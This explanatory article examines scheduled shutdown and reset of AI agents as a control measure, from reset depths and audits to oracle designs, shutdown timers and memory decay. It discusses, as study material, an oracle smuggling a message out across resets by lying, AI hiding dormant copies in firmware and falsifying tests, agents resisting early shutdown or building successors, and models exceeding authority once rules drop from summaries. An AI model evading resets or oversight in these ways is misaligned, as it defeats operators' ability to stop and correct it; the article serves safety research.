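# Periodic shutdown and reset of AI agents as a safety measure, and its limits

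## What a reset cycle is and what it erases

A reset cycle is a routine in which the operator of an AI agent stops the agent, audits its actions and restarts it from a known state. It runs on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. Some researchers and engineers propose it as a safety measure for agents that work for days or weeks with little supervision, since a long run gives an agent time to accumulate errors, store false information or follow a plan that nobody approved. A reset clears only some parts of an agent, so how well the measure works depends on where in the system these problems are stored.

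### The parts of an agent

Current AI agents consist of a large language model, which produces text, and software that turns some of that text into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes the result as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and begins again.

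The model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Its context is the text it can read during a run, including its instructions and recent actions. Many agents also have a memory store, which is a set of files or a database that keeps information between runs, and a workspace, which holds the files and running programs they work on. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop so that it can act. The agent also changes outside systems, such as mailboxes, payment services and other people's databases.

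UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals* describe an agent in which the model requests a command, the harness checks the request against its policy, and nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. Whoever controls the harness can therefore halt the agent without the model's cooperation.

Suppose a company has a coding agent work on its billing software for several weeks. The agent's weights are those of a commercial model. Its context fills up during the day with instructions, source code and test results. Its memory store holds a file of notes on the company's conventions and on fixes that failed. Its workspace is a private copy of the code, with half-finished changes and a few scripts it wrote for itself. It can also act on outside systems by sending changes to the company's shared code, commenting on support tickets and starting jobs on a test server. Every night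 at two o'clock, the company stops the agent, reviews its day and restarts it.

Agents differ in how much they keep from one run to the next. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a research prototype, Ark, that holds the record of its tool use in the computer's working memory and loses it when the program ends. Writing that record to disk would let a later run resume the work. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the code offered two equivalent login modules, and only a few stored lines recording a team decision showed which one the team had approved. Agents in a fresh session never repeated the earlier mistake when they had this record, but without it they guessed and repeated the mistake every time. The result was the same for a strong model and a weak one, because the team's decision could not be inferred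 from the code.

### Three depths of reset

In a context reset, the shallowest kind, the operator starts a new run with an empty context but keeps the memory store and workspace. A full state reset clears all three and restarts the agent with the same weights. Rollback replaces the model's weights with an earlier saved version. Software engineers also use "rollback" to mean restoring an agent's files or conversation, which leaves the weights unchanged.

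| Part of the system | Context reset | Full state reset | Rollback of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Leaves | Leaves | Replaces with an earlier version |
| Context | Erases | Erases | Leaves, unless the operator also resets it |
| Memory store | Leaves | Erases, or returns to a clean copy | Leaves, unless the operator also resets it |
| Workspace | Leaves | Erases, or returns to a clean copy | Leaves, unless the operator also resets it |
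| Harness | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Outside systems | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

After a context reset, the billing agent starts its morning run without yesterday's conversation, but it can still read yesterday's notes and continue with yesterday's files. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) inventoried one coding agent from the inside and counted six channels through which it survives such a reset. None of the six was the network, so cutting the agent's internet connection would not have closed any of them. This is one independent author's count for a single agent, and another harness could have more or fewer channels.

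A full state reset closes many such channels, but it also erases whatever useful work they carried. If the company wiped the workspace every night, the agent would never finish a task that takes longer than a day. A more practical version restores the last copy of the workspace that a reviewer accepted. Programmers have long been able to do this with code because version control keeps every earlier state of a project. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that the memory layer of coding agents does not use version control. An operator who wants to restore Monday's version of the agent's notes may therefore have to build a tool to do it.

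Clearing a memory store can also fail without anyone noticing. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, gave invented personal details to five commercial AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, then deleted the stored memory and questioned them again. The services disclosed substantially less after deletion, but all five still disclosed some of the details. The memory that users could see also held, on average, about 20 percent less than the services had stored. The researchers could not inspect the inner workings of these consumer products, and a company that runs its own memory store has more control. Even so, an empty memory page does not prove that a reset has cleared the store, so an operator has to test it.

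Rolling back to an earlier version of the model helps when someone has changed the model since then, for instance through further training, and the changed model behaves worse. Ordinary use leaves the weights unchanged, so a rollback cannot undo anything the billing agent picked up during the week.

No reset, however deep, changes the outside systems. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve systems that save and restore the state of agents and sorts them by what they restore: the harness's records, the workspace, or the entire virtual machine with its files and running programs. In the paper's model, restoring a saved copy returns the parts of the agent system that it covers to their earlier state but leaves the outside world as it is at that moment, even if the copy covers every internal part. If the billing agent wrote to a customer on Tuesday afternoon, a full state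 reset on Tuesday night deletes the agent's record of the message, but the customer still has the message. The agent may well send it again on Wednesday.

### One cycle, step by step

At two o'clock the operator first stops new actions by having the harness reject every tool request. The stop has to cover any sub-agents that the agent started. Reid and colleagues' list of multi-agent failures includes terminating a supervising agent while its sub-agents keep running, invisible and without oversight.

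Next the operator deals with actions already under way. To end a run cleanly, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), a design for software that manages agents, requires cancelling tool calls in progress, revoking the agent's access tokens, closing its sessions and saving a final audit record. Some calls cannot be cancelled. For example, a database update that has reached the test server will finish whatever happens to the agent. In such cases, the paper requires the system to record a compensating action or a limited repair plan.

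Once all activity has stopped, the operator copies everything the audit will need: the action log, the context, the memory store, the workspace and the agent's list of permissions. A copy made while the agent is still running can mix files from one moment with notes from another. The operator stores the copy where the agent cannot write, so that the agent cannot alter the evidence on its next run.

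This step must come before any clearing, because a reset destroys what explains the agent's conduct. Suppose the billing agent disabled a security check on Tuesday. The changed code shows what happened, but the reason may exist only in the context, perhaps as a misleading sentence on a web page the agent read or a line it added to its own notes. Sharma and Shah ask for a record of everything the system retrieved for the model, so that investigators can reconstruct what the agent could have known at a given moment. *Session management*, a documentation page for the widely used open-source agent OpenClaw, gives a location for archived transcripts of ordinary sessions, but it also describes an incognito mode that deletes the session and its transcript without an archive. After such a deletion, an auditor would have little to examine except the agent's effects on files and outside systems.

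A person or another program then audits the agent before it may restart. The reviewer compares the agent's log with its instructions, reads what the agent wrote to its memory store and may run a copy of it on test tasks.

Then the operator clears the parts covered by the chosen depth of reset and either restarts the agent or refuses to. An operator who refuses keeps the saved copy for investigation and leaves the work to people or a different agent. If the operator restarts the agent, the restored parts have to be consistent with one another. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes malicious code from a project, scans the result and records that it is clean. If the operator restores the files from before the removal but keeps the later record, the agent may release the malicious version as verified, because the record, though not forged, describes files that no longer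 exist. Effects outside the agent also need checking. After a restart, the OpenClaw software prompts the agent to inspect current files, processes, sub-agents and external actions before it continues, and to look into any uncertain effect before repeating the action.

### The choices in every scheme

Two companies could both claim to reset their agents and mean very different things. Every scheme has to settle four matters.

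- The interval may be an hour, a night or a month, or a number of tasks in place of a length of time.
- The depth determines whether yesterday's notes and files are there in the morning.
- The content of the audit can range from an automatic search for forbidden commands to a full reading of the log with behavioural tests.
- Somebody has to decide on the restart: the team that uses the agent, a separate safety team, or a program that applies a fixed rule.

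The last choice determines whether the audit can prevent a restart. If the billing team approves restarts and also depends on the agent's output, it has a reason to approve them even when the audit finds problems. If a program restarts the agent at half past two regardless of the findings, the agent's context is still reset each night, but nobody has to read the audit report before the agent runs again.

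### Off switches and existing practice

A reset cycle differs from the emergency off switch covered by emergency shutdown laws. People use an off switch when something has gone wrong, while a reset cycle also runs on ordinary nights. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading the maturity of AI agents, defines an emergency stop as a way for a person to quickly halt the agent, provided that this actually stops its ongoing work. An emergency stop erases nothing and includes no plan for a restart, whereas erasure and restart are the main steps of a reset cycle. Both require what *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls interruptibility, which means that people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. The principle sets no timetable for these interventions.

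The complete cycle combines separate proposals and engineering habits, and scheduled clearing comes from the habits. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents for thirty hours each on a simulated island to study play, not safety. They reset the agents' context every hour but kept their files. Their simulation also let them return the island to its original state each hour, which a company cannot do with its customers' mailboxes. Ordinary software has used scheduled resets too. In April 2026, OpenClaw opened a new session at 4:00 a.m. each day by default, and a daily reset was still the default in July. Its developers have since made the daily reset opt-in, so a session now continues until the user ends it unless the user turns the reset on.

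Auditing and restoring a trusted state come from the proposals, where a warning sign triggers the reset. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a framework for military agents, provides for a "belief reset" when an agent's measured resistance to its operators' corrections passes a set threshold. The operator then returns part or all of the agent's picture of the situation to a verified baseline, and an audit traces which sources contaminated it. *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (2026) describes a speculative design for future AI in which a separate watchdog blocks the agent's actions when certain measurements fall too low, clears the agent's temporary state, restores a saved set of weights and tests the system before letting it resume. This sequence comes close to the full cycle, but it too starts in response to a measurement rather than on a schedule.

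### Three positions and five questions

Supporters of scheduled resets give two reasons. Some want to limit long-term plans, since an agent that runs for only a day has less opportunity to pursue an aim that takes months. Others want to regularly clear out accumulated faults, such as false notes, stale assumptions and instructions planted by outsiders, and think this is worthwhile even if the agent has no hidden aim. Critics of scheduled resets would instead monitor agents continuously and stop them only on signs of trouble. They argue that a nightly reset interrupts many healthy agents and comes many hours too late to stop one that does harm in the morning.

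Much of this disagreement depends on facts about current systems. The first question is what survives in the weights. If training has given a model a disposition to deceive, meaning a stable tendency to do so in certain circumstances, that disposition will return every morning because the weights are the same. The second is how much passes from one run to the next through notes, files and outside systems, which may carry a plan or a fault as well as useful work. The third is whether reviewers can detect deception by an agent that may recognise an audit as a test and behave differently during it. The fourth is whether the agent accepts the scheduled stop, or works to delay it or prepare for it. The last is how much resets disrupt work. Every reset takes time, discards some knowledge and can interrupt a task at a bad moment, and the company with the billing agent faces this disruption every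 night.

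## The case that short lives limit long-term plans

Supporters of using resets to limit long-term plans argue from incentives. An agent that values only what happens during its present run has no reason to work on a plan that would produce results after that run ends. This argument depends on what the agent values, but a reset changes what it remembers. How much an agent remembers does not determine how far ahead its aims lie, so an agent with no memory of yesterday may still pursue an aim that is months away. Early proposals dealt mainly with memory, while later ones tried to build agents that do not care about the future.

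### The oracle with a reset button

The idea predates today's agents. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an "oracle", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Much of the danger is that an oracle can try to persuade its users to take actions it cannot take itself, and it can spread the attempt over many conversations.

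The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a much narrower oracle, which can answer only yes or no and whose operators reset it after every answer. Each answer then carries at most one bit of information, and the system that answers the second question has no record of the first. Manipulating someone over several weeks normally requires remembering what has already been said and how the person reacted, which Ord's oracle could not do.

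A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, states that resetting prevents "certain types of long term plans from emerging". It ranks resetting behind limits on the oracle's output, but ahead of limiting its input or running it inside layers of simulated computers. According to the paper, further research on any such restriction would probably achieve little, and work on what the AI is motivated to do would probably achieve more. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) makes the more specific claim that resetting would keep an oracle from using its answers for long-term social engineering, meaning manipulating people into giving access or help.

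A reset works better against some kinds of manipulation than others. *An AI-in-a-box success model*, a forum proposal, recommends frequently starting a new copy of the trained model on new hardware, which would erase whatever the AI had learned about the person talking to it. The proposal leaves open whether this would do much against a message that could persuade almost anyone, though such a message would probably have to be longer than one written for a particular person. A full state reset would erase the billing agent's knowledge that one engineer approves changes on Friday afternoons without reading them, but the weights would still contain the general knowledge that tired reviewers miss things.

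All this assumes that the reset erases the previous run. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, expected an unsafe AI of human-level ability to have motives to falsify its tests and to hide dormant copies of itself in firmware, the low-level software built into hardware devices. An operator who wipes the disks and restarts the machine would leave such a copy in place. Disconnecting from the internet would not help either, since the AI could still modify its hardware. Critical security flaws had come to light within the previous two years in every major software-isolation product they examined. They therefore regarded containment as a way to test an AI while researchers develop more robust safety properties, not as a long-term solution.

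### Sending a message across resets

Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, asked whether Ord's oracle could defeat its restrictions. He assumed that the AI is superintelligent and has goals that conflict with human ones, and looked for ways it could smuggle out a dangerous message that might help it escape or otherwise influence the world. He also considered how its human supervisors could respond. He concluded that the AI may be able to smuggle out such a message in principle. Whether it could in practice is unclear, and depends on how well it can hide that some of its answers are dishonest.

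A rough calculation shows why both halves of that conclusion are plausible. Suppose the message has 1,000 characters and each takes five bits, so the AI needs 5,000 yes/no answers to send it. After each reset, the AI does not know how many answers it has already given, so it cannot send the next bit in sequence. It could instead use a rule that turns the wording of each question into a number between 1 and 5,000, and send the bit at that position. Identical copies that reason the same way could all choose the same message and rule without communicating. If the positions come up at random, covering all of them would take about 45,000 questions on average. Someone outside would also have to notice the pattern and work out the rule.

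Copies that cannot communicate can still cooperate through what the field calls acausal trade, in which each does its share because it predicts that the others, reasoning alike, will do theirs. Armstrong's slides for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list "Reset, no acausal trade" among the conditions for one oracle design. The second condition matters because a reset cannot stop copies from coordinating this way.

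The harder problem for the AI is that it has to lie to send its message. Each bit of the message will match the true answer only about half the time, so if the oracle used every answer for its message, about half its answers would be false. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests that operators check a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has given them. If the oracle used one answer in a hundred for its message, about one in two hundred would be false, and checking 1,000 answers would give operators a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one false answer. At that rate, the message would also take about 4.5 million questions to send. The AI's best option would be to lie only where nobody can check the answer, or where a false answer looks like an honest mistake. It might have many opportunities to do so, because people would mostly want to ask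 a superintelligent oracle questions they can't answer themselves.

The billing agent can output far more information than Ord's oracle. It writes thousands of lines of code and comments a day, and a single sentence in a support ticket carries more information than a hundred yes/no answers. Resetting it every night would copy the resets in Ord's proposal without the limit on output. Häggström's AI still has its long-term goal after every reset because he assumes that the goal is part of the system the operators restart. An agent without such a goal would have nothing to smuggle past the resets.

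### The shutdown timer

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, has described such an agent using the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a numerical reward at each step and chooses actions to maximize the expected total. In many theoretical treatments the steps go on forever. This usually gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal, since it collects no reward once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known example is a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

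The theory does not require an endless future, however. An agent with access to a clock can have a reward function that changes with time. For the first N steps, davidad's agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 per step for its task. At the deadline, the reward depends only on whether the agent has shut down. If it has not, it receives a penalty of C × N, where C is greater than 1 and chosen by the designer. The agent can gain no reward after that.

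The guarantee follows from comparing two policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Call the agent's best policy A and suppose that it leads to shutdown with probability p. The most it can earn from the task is N, and its expected penalty is (1 − p) × C × N. Its expected total is therefore at most

N − (1 − p) × C × N.

Now suppose that some policy B shuts down for certain. B never pays the penalty, and rewards are never negative, so its total is at least 0 even if it does no useful work. Since A is the best policy, its total cannot be lower than B's:

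N − (1 − p) × C × N ≥ 0.

Dividing by N and rearranging gives p ≥ 1 − 1/C. With C = 100, an optimal agent shuts down with at least 99 percent probability.

For example, a laundry robot that makes one decision a second for ten minutes has N = 600. With C = 100, the penalty for missing the deadline is 60,000 points, while perfect folding earns 600. A policy with a 2 percent chance of missing the deadline has an expected penalty of 1,200 points, twice the most the robot could earn by folding, so it would do better to switch itself off at once. The result is usually stronger than the formula suggests. If the robot can earn 540 of the 600 points and also shut down for certain, the same comparison limits its chance of missing the deadline to 0.1 percent.

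A timer avoids a difficulty that MIRI's researchers met in trying to design an agent with an off switch. They wanted an agent that would try neither to prevent people from pressing the switch nor to make them press it, and reportedly gave up. With a timer, the agent has no switch press to influence, because the deadline arrives whatever it does. The agent also has no reason to tamper with its clock, because it would judge the tampering by its current reward function, under which running past the deadline is a disaster.

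The timer does not help an operator who wants to stop the agent early, because shutdown before the deadline still reduces the agent's reward and so gives it a reason to resist. davidad accepts that his design is hardly a form of corrigibility, meaning acceptance of correction from people, and that it might be better called bounded optimisation. In a reset cycle, the timer would give the billing agent a reason to stop at two in the morning but no reason to accept an emergency stop at noon. The proof is about ideal agents, so experiments on whether current models resist a stop address a separate question.

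The agent may also seek power within its time limit. If taking over the world takes at least a day, a robot with ten minutes has no reason to begin. But suppose it could protect itself from interference in two minutes. That would take a fifth of its working time, so it would be worthwhile if the robot saw a more than 20 percent chance that somebody would switch it off early. davidad still considers this a clear improvement on an agent with an endless future, for which even a tiny chance of shutdown could justify a long diversion from its task. This reasoning also suggests that a shorter interval is safer, because an agent can benefit from fewer harmful projects in an hour than in a month.

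### Trade, successors and doubt about the clock

The proof assumes that nothing after the deadline can affect the agent's reward before it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that other agents can break this assumption. The laundry robot might build a second AI that outlasts it and acquires resources over many years. The robot could promise some of these resources to somebody who helps with the folding now. A helper who will be around to collect them gives the robot a reason to act for the long term, even though it still cares only about its ten minutes. davidad agreed and added the problem to his list of caveats. His construction avoids only the additional incentives that an endless future creates, not those that come from the task and its surroundings.

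The partner may not need to be long-lived. Another critic suggested that short-lived agents with overlapping runs could trade with one another, so that the network as a whole pursues long-term power even though no member plans beyond its own deadline. A company that runs dozens of agents and resets them at different hours would create such overlaps. Resetting them all at the same time would remove the overlaps among its own agents, but not those with other companies' agents or with human partners.

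Successors are a problem even without trade. An agent that modifies itself or writes another agent to help with its task has no particular reason to give the new one a time limit. Suppose the billing agent writes a small program that watches for failed payments and leaves it on the test server. The program may still be running after the billing agent has stopped on time. The timer's reward function checks only whether the original agent has shut down. Its designer would have to define shutdown to include everything the agent started, which is much harder to specify.

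The agent might also build a successor to make sure it gets shut down, in case its own attempt fails. A critic of the timer argued that this uncertainty could give the agent a strong incentive to keep control of the world after it shuts down. davidad first replied that the proof already assumes a policy that shuts down with certainty, perhaps in the slightly stronger form that the agent can combine any outside action with a certain shutdown. He acknowledges that real machines offer no such certainty. He also replied that the designer should keep C moderate, so that building a successor is not worthwhile for the agent.

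For example, suppose that even the laundry robot's most careful attempt to shut down has a 0.1 percent chance of failing. The table gives the expected loss from that fault for three values of C. This loss is the most the robot would give up to remove the fault.

| C | Penalty for missing the deadline | Lowest chance of shutdown, if a certain shutdown is possible | Expected loss from a 0.1 percent fault |
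|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,000 points | 90 percent | 6 points |
| 100 | 60,000 points | 99 percent | 60 points |
| 1,000 | 600,000 points | 99.9 percent | 600 points |

At C = 1,000, the penalty for the fault equals the value of all the laundry, so the robot would give up the whole task to guard against the fault. At C = 100, it would give up at most a tenth of the task. Raising the penalty to get a firmer guarantee therefore also gives the agent a stronger motive to take drastic steps to secure its own shutdown.

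The critic objected that this reply works only if the agent has to give something up for insurance. An agent that finishes its task with half a day left can spend that time on even very small improvements in its expected reward. davidad agreed that it would help to combine the timer with satisficing, in which an agent stops looking for improvements once a result is good enough. He suggested, without working out the details, that the agent could minimise something like its energy use after reaching the maximum reward.

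An agent unsure of the time would tend to stop early, provided that it can stop for certain. This answers another objection, that such an agent will keep working in case its clock is wrong. If it stops too early, it loses at most the N points of the task, but if it stops too late, it loses C × N. With C = 100, it would have to be about 99 percent sure that time remained before it was worth going on.

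One critic imagined that the agent would try to build a time machine to improve its past rewards. davidad answered that the agent could gain at most the reward of the original task, which is far less than the penalty for failing to shut down. He added that every reinforcement learning algorithm he knew of treats past reward as fixed.

### Agents that people redeploy every few days

A reset cycle restarts the agent, whereas the timer only ends it. One reader of davidad's proposal suggested combining the two by having the agent pause itself after a set number of seconds, when someone would decide whether to continue and for how long. Operators could shorten the steps as agents became more dangerous.

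davidad replied that his Open Agency Architecture, a larger scheme for using advanced AI safely, already contains this routine at two levels. Its top-level agents have time limits of roughly a few days, and human operators decide whether to redeploy each one. While it runs, a top-level agent hands most tasks to narrower agents with much tighter limits. The top-level model itself decides whether to redeploy those, as people could not make so many decisions at that speed. The billing agent's nightly stop would correspond to the upper level, and the lower one would consist of sub-agents that each fix a single bug and then end.

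As a condition of this arrangement, davidad requires that reward from after a pause not count towards actions the agent took before it. Training changes a model's weights so that actions which led to reward become more likely. If later reward counted, training would favour agents that act with the next run in mind, for instance by making a good impression on whoever decides whether to redeploy them.

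A company could easily break this condition without noticing. Suppose it resets its billing agent every night but further trains the model each quarter on how many customers renewed their contracts. That training rewards actions for their effects over three months, so the agent would have a long horizon even though each run is short. Anyone who wants resets to limit planning would have to check both the reset interval and the period over which training measured success.

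### The agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, developed the most elaborate mathematical version of the idea. Their agent works in episodes, each with a fixed number of steps, and chooses actions to maximise only its reward in the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, it displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives 0 for all remaining steps. There is also a time limit.

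Such an agent gains nothing from power in the outside world. It could persuade the operator to do something after leaving the room, but by then all the rewards it cares about are final. The safety argument depends on the room keeping the agent from influencing the outside world during the episode, and on rewards ending when the operator leaves. It does not depend on erasing the agent's memory, since the agent remembers its earlier episodes and learns from them.

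Even so, Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this reasoning. The agent has to learn what determines its rewards, and two explanations may fit everything it has seen: its reward is either the number the operator types or the number stored in a certain memory cell of the computer. If the agent believed the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the cell. Both explanations predict the same rewards as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so experience alone won't rule out the dangerous one.

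They solve this by making the agent prefer models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model's starting weight is multiplied by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each additional memory cell it uses. If β is one half, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. A model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens only has to track the room. A model in which outside events change the reward during the episode also has to track those events, so it should need more memory.

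The proof rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the models the agent considers include the true description of the world. The set of models must therefore be enormous, and Cohen and colleagues accept that nobody could run the algorithm in practice. The second is that every sufficiently accurate model of the dangerous kind uses more memory than the true one. They offer modest support for this, reporting that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better-performing programs on a public set of test environments. They also make the standard computer science assumption that nobody has tampered with the computer.

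Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models, and keeps to them, approaches 1 as the designer makes β smaller. The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes this takes, so it gives no assurance about the early ones. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent is honest, because the agent earns its reward by convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is correct. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this kind of deception dangerous, since people could discover the error later and ask for the best arguments against the next proposal.

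The billing agent has no sealed room. It acts on outside systems throughout the day, and the results can affect its success before two o'clock, so power over the outside world may be useful to it within a single run. The proof does not apply to such an agent, even if the company could ensure that it cared only about one day.

A related design, the counterfactual oracle, protects against manipulation through answers. A random event determines whether anyone will read a given answer. If people will read it, the episode ends before they do, and the oracle gets no reward. If nobody will, the episode continues until the correct answer is known, and the oracle is rewarded for accuracy. The oracle therefore does best by answering as though nobody will read the answer. If asked to forecast a bank's share price, for example, it has no incentive to make a prediction that would come true by causing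 a panic.

A sceptic of this design imagined an oracle that gives the same manipulative answer to every question until somebody reads it and acts on it, which would earn the oracle the maximum reward. One of the design's inventors replied that the oracle's reward covers only the current episode, so it has no incentive to influence what happens later. The sceptic asked whether this simply assumed that the AI would behave well. The inventor answered that designers choose the oracle's reward, so they can in theory define it for single episodes and train the oracle on it.

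### Whether training produces such an agent

That answer is sound for an agent that maximises the reward its designers specify, but training does not guarantee such an agent. Training adjusts a model's weights until its behaviour earns high reward in the training situations, and different internal goals can produce the same behaviour there. davidad warned that unless the method guarantees an optimal policy, training may produce a mesa-optimiser, a model that pursues a goal of its own. Such a model might respect the time limit in familiar situations and plan beyond it in new ones. Calculating the optimal policy exactly would avoid this, but it is usually infeasible for agents with rich perception and many possible actions. He regarded the problem as the main obstacle to using his timer in practice.

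Imitation makes the problem worse because people plan years ahead and try to stay alive to carry out their plans. davidad noted that if a short task consists of imitating people, the reward directly encourages the long-term behaviour that the timer was meant to discourage. He offered no remedy for this within the design. Large language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, so the billing agent's model has learned from a great deal of writing by and about people with long-term plans. The company also never gave it a reward function with a deadline.

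Developers could try to train for short horizons directly. In the discussion of the timer, one participant suggested numbering the training periods, telling the model which one it is in, letting it shut itself down, and making the reward negative after a certain period. The model might then learn to run for a few periods and stop. Another participant thought researchers were too pessimistic about this approach. He argued that engineers already routinely build agents with short horizons, and that the belief that nobody knows how comes partly from theoretical models that define every advanced AI as having an infinite horizon.

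His point is fair for systems designed around a specified objective, such as a controller that plans a few seconds ahead. It is weaker for an agent built on a general language model, whose goals nobody can read from a formula. The operator can set the length of a run precisely, but a short run removes the motive for long-term planning only if training produced a model whose goals do not extend to the next run. Otherwise, the reset has to limit planning by erasing the plan itself.

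## The case that resets clear accumulated faults

Another case for scheduled resets requires no assumptions about an agent's goals. An agent can get worse during long use even though its weights stay the same, because its context, memory store and workspace keep changing. A billing agent that started on Monday may by Friday be relying on outdated notes or on text that a stranger put in a support ticket. If that material is causing its errors, restarting the agent from a known state removes it, and nobody has to identify the specific note or sentence first.

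### Why restarts help ordinary software

Engineers were restarting working programs long before AI agents existed. In *Software Rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) described stopping a long-running program in an orderly way before it fails and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. They built a reusable module for this at the telephone company AT&T, which used it in systems including one that collected billing data. A typical fault that a restart clears is a memory leak, in which a program keeps reserving memory without releasing it. The program runs well for days, then crashes when the machine runs out of memory.

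In their model, a freshly started program is robust but after a while becomes likely to fail, although it may still appear to work. A restart makes it robust again. Suppose a program cannot fail in its first week and has a 5 percent chance of failing on each day after that. Restarting it every week prevents all failures. If the chance is 5 percent a day from the start, a weekly restart prevents none, because a new run is as likely to fail as an old one.

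The US Federal Aviation Administration has ordered airlines to restart the Boeing 787 for similar reasons. Its 2015 order concerned a software counter in the units that control the aircraft's generators. The counter overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, and all the units could then enter a fail-safe mode together and cut the AC power, even in flight. The figure matches a counter that adds one every hundredth of a second and overflows at 2³¹, which takes about 248.6 days. Airlines temporarily had to switch the power off and on before the 248 days were up, while Boeing worked on new software. In 2016 the regulator ordered a power cycle at least every 21 days, because all three flight control modules could reset at once after 22 days. A further order in 2020 dealt with a fault that appeared after 51 days.

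Switching the power off works, even though it leaves the faulty code unchanged, because the failure depends on a number that has built up since the last start and takes weeks or months to build up again. Likewise, a scheduled reset of an AI agent helps only if it clears whatever contains the fault, and the fault returns slowly enough that most of the next run is free of it.

### Instructions buried in a long context

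The operator's instructions usually come at the beginning of an agent's context. The model weighs the whole context each time it produces text, and the instructions become a smaller part of that context as the run goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews 2024 work by Li and colleagues, who found that models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They suspected that the growing conversation gradually outweighs the original instruction. *Slipstream* (2026) also cites falls in accuracy of between 13.9 and 85 percent as contexts grew, even though all the relevant information was still there.

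A context reset clears this fault completely, since the new run begins with the instructions and little else. But if eight rounds are enough to weaken their effect, an agent that takes hundreds of steps a day will develop the fault again within hours.

Some newer models also have much less trouble with long contexts. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, gave several models the full record of 50 sessions and asked about facts from the first eight. The record was about 122,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) long. GPT-4o mini answered 8 percent of the questions correctly, while Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 97 percent. But these questions tested recall, and a model that can recall a rule when asked may still fail to follow it.

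### Rules that summaries leave out

When a context is nearly full, most harnesses have the model summarise the run so far, discard the original text and continue from the summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes between rules lost in this way and rules that are buried. A rule that the summary omits is gone, whereas a buried rule is still in the context and the model may yet act on it.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how often summaries omit rules. They had agents rebuild existing command-line programs under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three, and by the tenth about two were missing. At the lowest threshold in the study, where the harness summarised after every 160,000 tokens, the GPT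 models went through 15 to 28 summaries per run, so ten is a realistic number for a long run.

The quality of the work gave little sign of this. Across three sets of long tasks, scores barely changed with the frequency of summaries in the two largest-context models that summarised often enough to test. However, an older model with a smaller context saw its score for reproducing research papers fall from about 0.60 to 0.38. Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the agent's progress being saved on disk, where the agent can reread it, while the rules exist only in the context. An operator who looked only at the finished program would not know that the agent had lost the rule against copying.

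A model can lose safety rules when it summarises its context, even if it is told to preserve them. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested such an instruction on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that 53 percent of the safety rules survived one round of summarising and 10 percent survived five. Losing these rules can change what an agent does. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), models worked on legitimate tasks that gave them an opportunity to exceed their authority. They never did so when they had the full context or a summary that kept the limits on their authority, but they did in 87 percent of cases when the summary omitted those limits.

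A context reset restores the operator's standing instructions word for word, but it deletes everything a user said during the run, including many rules that exist nowhere else. Salle and colleagues found that summaries in real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. If an engineer tells the billing agent in the morning not to touch the refund table, a reset that night erases the order unless somebody wrote it down. The results of *The Missing Boundary* suggest that a simpler remedy is to have the harness copy the rules unchanged into every summary.

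### Outdated and missing facts in memory

A context reset does not clear faults in the memory store. Zhu and colleagues studied these faults with AgingBench, a test suite first released in May 2026 and since revised. It covers more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each, with ten memory systems and six models from the GPT and Claude families. A program generates a long series of conversations with a fictional user and plants facts in them. For example, the agent might learn the user's library membership number in the first session and those of the user's uncle and cousin later. In the main experiments, the agent answers questions at ten points between sessions 8 and 50, and a program checks the answers against a key.

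Apart from a comparison in which models read the entire history, the agent carries forward only what its memory system has stored, so it effectively goes through a context reset before every session. It declines all the same, in four ways:

- Compression means that the memory system drops a fact when it writes or rewrites its notes.
- Interference means that the fact is still in memory, but similar entries crowd it out.
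- Revision errors occur when a fact has changed and the agent answers with an old version.
- Maintenance losses occur when an operation on the agent, such as replacing the model that writes its memory, removes facts it had kept.

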